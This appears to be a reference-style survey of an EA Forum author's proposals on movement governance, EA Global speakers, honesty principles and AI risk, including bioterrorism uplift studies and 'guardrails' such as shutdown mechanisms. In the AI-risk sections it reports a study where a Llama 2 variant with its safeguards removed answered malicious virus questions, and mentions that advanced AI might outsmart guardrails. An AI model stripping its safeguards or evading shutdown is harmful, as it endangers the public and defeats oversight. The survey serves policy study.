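Thirteen days after the list, freedomandutility (2022) posted *A libertarian socialist's view on how EA can improve*, which is about who makes decisions in the movement and received 143 karma. It argued that many expected value estimates depend on belief, so self-interest can bias them without anyone noticing. The movement should therefore adopt safeguards before there is proof of bad decisions, and accept their drawbacks. The post proposed that each person hold a leadership or board role at only one EA organisation, that grantmakers explain every approved grant on the Forum within a set time, such as a month, and that members vote on grants that a funder scores just above or just below its bar.

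Borderline grants are a good choice for a vote because a funder is nearly indifferent about them, so by its own estimates a wrong decision does little harm. Those estimates also imply little benefit from a right decision, so the vote does much good only if the funder's judgement is biased. Guy Raveh doubted that the proposed electorate would correct such a bias. He argued that restricting the vote to people with high karma would favour those with free time and popular opinions, and that restricting it to people admitted to EA Global would let funders choose the voters. He preferred an organisation with a small membership fee.

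Chris Leong said the limit on board roles would worsen governance, because a new organisation could not recruit someone already running another one well. freedomandutility thought board experience outside the movement would be about as useful. freedomandutility had also asked sceptics to consider whether they would want EA organisations to be more integrated. Ben West, who worked for the charity that then housed CEA, answered that he would, because even the largest EA organisations were tiny and missed out on economies of scale.

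West also wanted estimates of how much staff time the transparency would take and examples of past mistakes it would have caught. freedomandutility agreed that these would help but had no time to produce them, and knew of no outright corruption. One suggested example was 80,000 Hours' decision to start listing several jobs at OpenAI, which might have been scrutinised earlier if 80,000 Hours had explained it. The post started from the premise that there would be no evidence of whether the reforms worked, which leaves an organisation unable to tell whether a safeguard is worth the staff time.

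*Now that we trust senior EAs less* (freedomandutility, 2023), a short follow-up posted in January, linked to the same reforms in response to new controversies over prominent figures in the movement. It fell to −17 karma. JWS agreed with much of the substance but downvoted the post because it was so thin and its title seemed unkind, so karma is evidently a poor measure of support for a proposal.

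The Donation Election, in which Forum users vote on how to divide a pot of donations, is probably the closest thing to adoption. *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024) lists it among the Forum's events. It resembles the post's idea of a pooled fund that donors control by voting, but gives users no say over the large funders' grants.

### Speakers at EA Global

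In *Decentralising EA*, freedomandutility (2023) proposed that anyone accepted to EA Global should be able to apply to speak, and that the organisers should judge ideas for talks without knowing who submitted them. The post cited a 2023 statement by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that he would avoid giving the conference's opening and closing talks. The writer found the existing selection process opaque and thought that most talks went to people with high status in the community. They expected blind selection to bring in new voices, reduce groupthink and make the movement's reputation less dependent on a few prominent people.

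Isobel P, who chose content for EA Global at CEA, replied with the first detailed account of how CEA selected speakers. She relied most on calls with trusted advisers, such as grantmakers who knew a field well. An advisory board of 30 people had once suggested names in a spreadsheet, but by 2023 most were too busy. She also searched the Forum, recent grants, news and academic work. Anyone could suggest a speaker, including themselves, through an open form. Among people with enough expertise, she first approached those from underrepresented groups, and she favoured people who had not spoken before. She tried not to consult colleagues and friends too often, so that speaking would not depend on personal connections.

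She objected that open, blinded applications would reward the pushiest people, while much of the best content came from busy experts who would never apply. She also argued that the value of a talk often depends on who gives it. She expected less diversity than the writer hoped for, because in her experience people from underrepresented groups were less likely to put themselves forward. She thought the idea might deserve a trial at a smaller event.

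Kaleem, a contractor on EAGxNYC, a conference organised by a local team with CEA's support, said that his event was already taking speaker applications, though without blinding them. He thought about 30% of applicants were people the organisers wouldn't have thought to ask. His estimate is some evidence that open calls reach people outside the organisers' network, which was half of freedomandutility's case. But it covers applicants rather than the speakers chosen, and it doesn't show how good their talks were or how many came from underrepresented groups. Kaleem added that unknown speakers need more vetting and are riskier.

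Blinding itself was less well received. Jeff Kaufman noted that a journal's reviewer can read the whole article, while a conference organiser sees only a proposal. freedomandutility conceded that many talks draw on the speaker's own experience, and proposed partial blinding instead, in which applicants would describe any experience they planned to talk about. The writer also suggested starting with a few slots. Robi Rahman described a process close to partial blinding that was used at EAGxBerkeley in 2022. People offering short talks first sent slides, which organisers could anonymise, and those whose slides were good enough then presented over a video call, which could not be anonymised.

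Once blinding was mostly dropped, the proposal was close to what CEA's open form and EAGxNYC already did. Isobel P said she would suggest it to EAGx organisers, but it is unclear whether any of them tried a blinded round. New speakers might not have changed the balance of subjects much. Robinson reported that a third of the main-stage content at the 2023 EA Globals covered several causes at once. Of the rest, 64% was on existential risk, 21% on global health and 15% on animal welfare. He attributed CEA's priorities partly to its staff's views and to its main funder, and an application form would not change either.

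### Honesty and non-violence

*PR risks come from the extremes* (freedomandutility, 2023) uses the fall of FTX to argue that extreme members often do the most damage to a movement's reputation. The writer understood FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to have held an extreme form of utilitarianism with little respect for honesty. Such views are rare among effective altruists, but the chance of having an extreme member rises as the movement grows. If each member independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something terrible in the movement's name, a movement of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of a scandal and one of 10,000 has about a 63% chance.

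freedomandutility therefore wanted CEA to add honesty and non-violence as the fifth and sixth of its principles. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and Founders Pledge should explicitly condemn stealing in order to give. The writer warned that violence against people seen as bad actors might become more likely as advanced AI approached, and urged the movement to commit itself before anything happened.

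Habryka, who had helped found EA Global, pointed out that Bankman-Fried had been a central figure, not a fringe one, and that the core of a community can hold more extreme beliefs than its edges. freedomandutility edited the post to distinguish holding extreme beliefs from being on the fringe. The distinction matters in practice because advice from local organisers may reach a newcomer with alarming opinions but would do little to restrain a billionaire funding the movement. The limits on concentrated power in the writer's December post seem more relevant to restraining such a donor.

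Shakeel Hashim doubted that either value could work as a principle, arguing that it was right to use violence against the Nazis and to lie to them about Jews in hiding. freedomandutility replied that collaboration was on the list even though it isn't always right either, and that a rule which holds in 99% of cases is good enough. That deals with the exceptions, but Hashim's other point is harder to answer. He said that almost everyone already accepts that honesty matters, and that people who lie usually think they have found an exception.

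The writer's main argument was that the principles would protect the movement's reputation if somebody broke them. Jason thought that words alone would convince few outsiders. He proposed a commitment to return any donation tainted by fraud, with interest, up to ten years later, and thought this would also deter some fraudsters. For example, a fraudster who cares only about the movement might have a 50% chance of getting caught, with donations worth 100 to the movement and exposure doing it 60 of harm. If the movement keeps the money either way, the fraud is worth 70 to it on average. If it returns the money when he is caught, the fraud is worth 20 on average. Linch replied that real fraudsters have many other motives, such as fear of prison. He added that if returning the money is best for the movement's reputation, a fraudster who wants the movement to thrive would want the money returned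 anyway.

Aaron Gertler argued that the fourth principle, collaborative spirit, already covered honesty and non-violence, since its text called for honesty and compassion and rejected the idea that the ends justify the means. freedomandutility agreed about honesty but not non-violence, and wanted each listed separately for emphasis.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* sets out the organisation's five guiding principles from 2017, which eleven organisations endorsed. One was integrity, with a promise to be "honest and trustworthy". 80,000 Hours' *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022) explains that a new introduction to the movement then reduced the list to four values. freedomandutility wanted to extend this shorter list.

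| Date | Main principles | Place of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Commitment to others, scientific mindset, openness, integrity, collaborative spirit | Part of integrity |
| 2022 | Prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truthseeking, collaborative spirit | Part of collaborative spirit |
| 2024 | Scope sensitivity, scout mindset, impartiality, recognition of tradeoffs | Integrity mentioned in a footnote |
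| February 2026 | The same four, with eight secondary principles and tools | Not mentioned |

In 2024 Robinson, who had recently become CEA's chief executive, gave a reason for the omission. He thought the principle of integrity was true and extremely important, but less distinctive of effective altruism than the core four, because many other communities would embrace it too. freedomandutility wanted the list to work more like a code of conduct, which can include a rule such as honesty even if nearly everyone already agrees with it. Arepo, commenting on Robinson's post, wanted to add transparency as well, partly because the movement demands it of the charities it assesses.

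The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has not adopted the proposal. Its *Core EA principles* lists neither honesty nor non-violence, although a note on consequentialism warns against "ends justify the means" reasoning. When CEA revised the separate introduction on effectivealtruism.org to match its four principles, it mistakenly dropped the paragraph on collaborative spirit, then restored it after readers complained. The restored paragraph still includes a commitment to "high standards of honesty, integrity, and compassion", but does not mention violence.

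## Posts on AI risk and AI governance

In November 2023 freedomandutility posted *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a link to someone else's essay on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many readers with the EA Forum. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. freedomandutility added only a request and the two claims from the essay that they most agreed with.

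freedomandutility argued that academic research does not provide strong evidence that existing models increase the risk of bioterrorism, and that policy papers are too confident about this risk and cite research that doesn't support them. The post called for better experiments on whether "future, frontier models", meaning the most capable ones, would increase it. freedomandutility wanted bodies like the British and American AI safety institutes, which the two governments were then setting up, to include such experiments in their tests. The risk could still be large if nobody has measured it properly.

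### Why the comparison group needs the internet

The linked essay, *Propaganda or Science*, criticises a policy paper for citing the danger of bioweapons to argue that some highly capable models are too dangerous to open-source (release for anyone to download and modify). That danger counts against releasing a model only if the model gives people something they could not get by other means.

To test that, researchers have to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task beyond what their other resources allow. Suppose 50 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with a chatbot's help and 20 succeed. If 18 of another 50 succeed with only ordinary internet access, the difference could easily be luck. If only 5 do, the chatbot probably helped a lot. The second group needs internet access because otherwise researchers would credit the chatbot with everything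 a search engine could have done. Researchers also need to assign people to the groups at random, so that the more skilled or motivated ones don't end up together.

A commenter, alix.pham, quoted the abstract of a new paper from the biologist Kevin Esvelt's team, which had no comparison group using Google. Hackathon participants asked two versions of Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, openly malicious questions about how to obtain a dangerous virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version without its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. After criticism on LessWrong, the researchers agreed that, without a group using Google, their paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but they maintained that more capable models would. Their concession supports freedomandutility's first claim.

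Most commenters on freedomandutility's post accepted that the evidence was weak but disagreed about what to do. Ulrik Horn thought strong statements had been fair before anyone had time to run studies, but that people should revisit them as AI policy gained traction. Chris Leong thought that even a study without a control group justified temporary regulation while researchers prepared better tests. Minh Nguyen wrote that models speed up one of several steps towards a weapon, and that restricting open models for that reason seemed as disproportionate as restricting the internet to stop terrorism.

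Leong also objected to asking whether the information is available elsewhere, because a model can make things worse by removing small inconveniences, even if a determined person could have found everything online. He is right, but a trial with an internet group would detect this effect, because it measures what people in each group manage to do.

SammyDMartin guessed that AI might raise the risk by about 20%, which would still be unacceptable because the risk was already too high. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people were 1%, a 20% increase would add 20,000 expected deaths a year, so even a modest increase could justify a lot of precaution.

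In another exchange, about how bad the worst attacks could be, sphor cited David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that biological risk is as plausible as effective altruists think. David Mathers replied that Thorstad was mostly writing about existential risk. AI could help somebody start a pandemic that kills many people even if the chance of extinction remained tiny. Someone with freedomandutility's doubts about longtermism would still have reason to care about such a pandemic.

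The commenter denyeverywhere thought the post had skipped the essay's most important accusation, that Open Philanthropy was funding low-quality science, either carelessly or intentionally. freedomandutility had not endorsed that accusation and did not reply to any of the comments.

### The evidence since 2023

Daniel Greene said in the thread that RAND, an American research organisation, and Gryphon Scientific were writing up an experiment of the kind freedomandutility wanted. Teams playing terrorists had drawn up attack plans, some using only internet search and others also using a language model. A Forum post reported the result under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. The models gave some troubling answers, but these generally repeated information readily available online. The researchers wanted more sensitive tests, with more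 models and participants.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about the models of the time. It recommended studying the whole chain from developing a harmful substance to using it. Planning is only one step in that chain, so RAND's result left open whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

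*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned some participants to use AI models from mid-2025 and the rest to use only the internet. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. This is much better evidence than anything freedomandutility could have cited in 2023, and it supports the same conclusion.

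It cannot rule out a modest effect, though. If 5% of people would finish the tasks unaided, a trial with two groups of about 76 would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Detecting a 20% relative increase like the one SammyDMartin had in mind, from 5% to 6%, would take about 8,000 people in each group. The experiments freedomandutility asked for can therefore detect a large uplift or show that one is unlikely, but they will rarely settle whether a small one exists.

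Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has meanwhile become more cautious. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Anthropic judged a still newer model not to have reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. He agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

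Anthropic's decision doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the models that Hong and colleagues tested. The trial also measured only whether novices got further with a set of laboratory tasks, while Anthropic had to decide whether to treat a model as dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. A company can reasonably take such precautions before a trial has shown uplift, because trials take months and a mistake could do enormous harm.

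Results from novices are also weak evidence about people with training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports a concern that AI could let people who already have expertise do more damage than before. It says that the most serious warnings rest on limited evidence, and that informed people still disagree because nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled attack.

freedomandutility's first claim was therefore right about the models of 2023, and the laboratory trial suggests that it still held in mid-2025. It would be a mistake to repeat it about the models of late 2026 on the strength of those results.

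### Guardrails and goal-directedness

In *Guardrails vs goal directedness in AI alignment*, freedomandutility discussed what safety researchers should work on. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Many effective altruists see this work as a way to reduce existential risk, but the scientist Michael Nielsen has argued that "practical alignment work is accelerationist". In his view, it brings dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful to customers, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments.

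freedomandutility's answer was to divide the work in two. "Guardrails" are meant to stop a system from doing the worst thing possible. Examples are emergency shutdown mechanisms, tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reporting and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. "Improving goal-directedness" is meant to get a system to do the best thing possible. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. A system that its owners can shut down is still not very useful if nobody can direct it towards a goal, so guardrails should speed up AI much less. freedomandutility concluded that people who fear acceleration should consider putting guardrails first.

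A commenter objected that a sufficiently advanced AI could outsmart any guardrail, and that guardrails only limit the damage from an unaligned system and don't help to create an aligned one. freedomandutility thought the second point was good, but replied to the first that a superintelligent AI was equally likely to outsmart attempts to shape its goals. They added that the suggestion was for people who would accept a long delay in getting an aligned superintelligence, or give it up altogether, rather than for those who want one as soon as possible.

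"Equally likely" seems too strong. If training gives a system the intended goals, it has no reason to evade them, while a system with bad goals always has a reason to get around a guardrail. But training can fail without anyone noticing, leaving only the guardrails, which is an argument for using both training and guardrails.

The division is also less clear than the post suggests. Developers use RLHF to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, which provides a guardrail but also improves the product. A reassuring risk assessment can make a system more acceptable to governments, which is one of the ways Nielsen thinks alignment work accelerates AI. Guardrails probably do accelerate AI less, but the post gives no evidence of how much less.

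A better argument for the same advice comes from the rule freedomandutility applied to ageing research, that charity should generally avoid problems companies have a strong incentive to solve. AI companies will pay to make their models follow instructions whether or not effective altruists help. They have less to gain from incident reports or from tests that might delay a release, so an extra person probably makes more difference working on those.

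Some guardrails have since become ordinary policy. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, under voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

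### Advocacy and backlash

freedomandutility's views on how to campaign for AI policy appear in comments rather than posts. One, collected in *All of freedomandutility's Comments + Replies*, comes from a thread about the Overton window, the range of ideas that people take seriously at a given time. Campaigners sometimes make a radical demand in the hope of widening that range. The person who started the thread thought that AI safety advocates relied on this picture too much. Busy policymakers judge proposals partly by who else supports them, so an extreme demand can make moderate allies look unreasonable. The more effective people in Washington seemed to look for small wins that make the next request smaller.

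freedomandutility added that radical proposals can also mobilise coalitions that already oppose AI safety policies. The writer's example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, whose "public discussion of nuking data centres" had in their view "poisoned the well". That description is loose. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

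Another participant gave reasons to expect the opposite effect. A high opening demand tends to pull a negotiation towards it. People who privately hold an unpopular view may admit to it once somebody else has. Some research on social movements finds that a radical wing increases support for moderate demands, although other studies have had different results. freedomandutility gave no evidence that Yudkowsky's article had produced a backlash, and the person who started the thread knew of little systematic evidence either way.

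By September 2026, leaders of several large AI companies had publicly supported slowing development, and the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers were suing the companies over an alleged agreement to do so. The idea of a slowdown had clearly become respectable, but these events don't show whether Yudkowsky's article hastened or delayed that change.

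Two of freedomandutility's more general comments on policy fit this caution. In one, freedomandutility writes that campaigners should nearly always try to depoliticise an issue, because left and right will each hold power about half the time in about half the places. In the other, from a discussion of charities that work on aid policy, they write that credentials matter a great deal in advocacy, especially for people building a network almost from scratch. NickLaing replied that credentials might get advocates more meetings without changing more minds. Ben Millwood thought non-experts could manage if they campaigned for one specific policy, since they would have less to learn. Both replies would also apply to AI policy, where many advocates are newcomers.

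### AI among the other causes

In the undated comment on how the movement has changed, freedomandutility listed shifts from technical AI safety research to AI governance and policy, and from biosecurity in general to the overlap between AI and biology.

The second shift complicates freedomandutility's forecast that biosecurity was more likely than AI safety to become less pressing than global health. If AI makes biological attacks easier, biosecurity may stay pressing for as long as AI safety does. In the same comment, freedomandutility allowed for such surprises, writing that new causes may emerge and that the movement should grow so that more people with "optimiser's mindsets" can switch between causes as priorities change. However, people who leave a field give up much of the expertise and many of the contacts that made them useful in it.

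The writer has also asked about uses of AI in global health and development, and in one comment wondered whether a charity could use language models to translate primary school books into local languages and help teachers plan lessons. NickLaing saw definite possibilities, perhaps in marking too, but noted that many primary schools in poorer countries rely on rote learning, which raises the question of how much of that teaching is worth automating.
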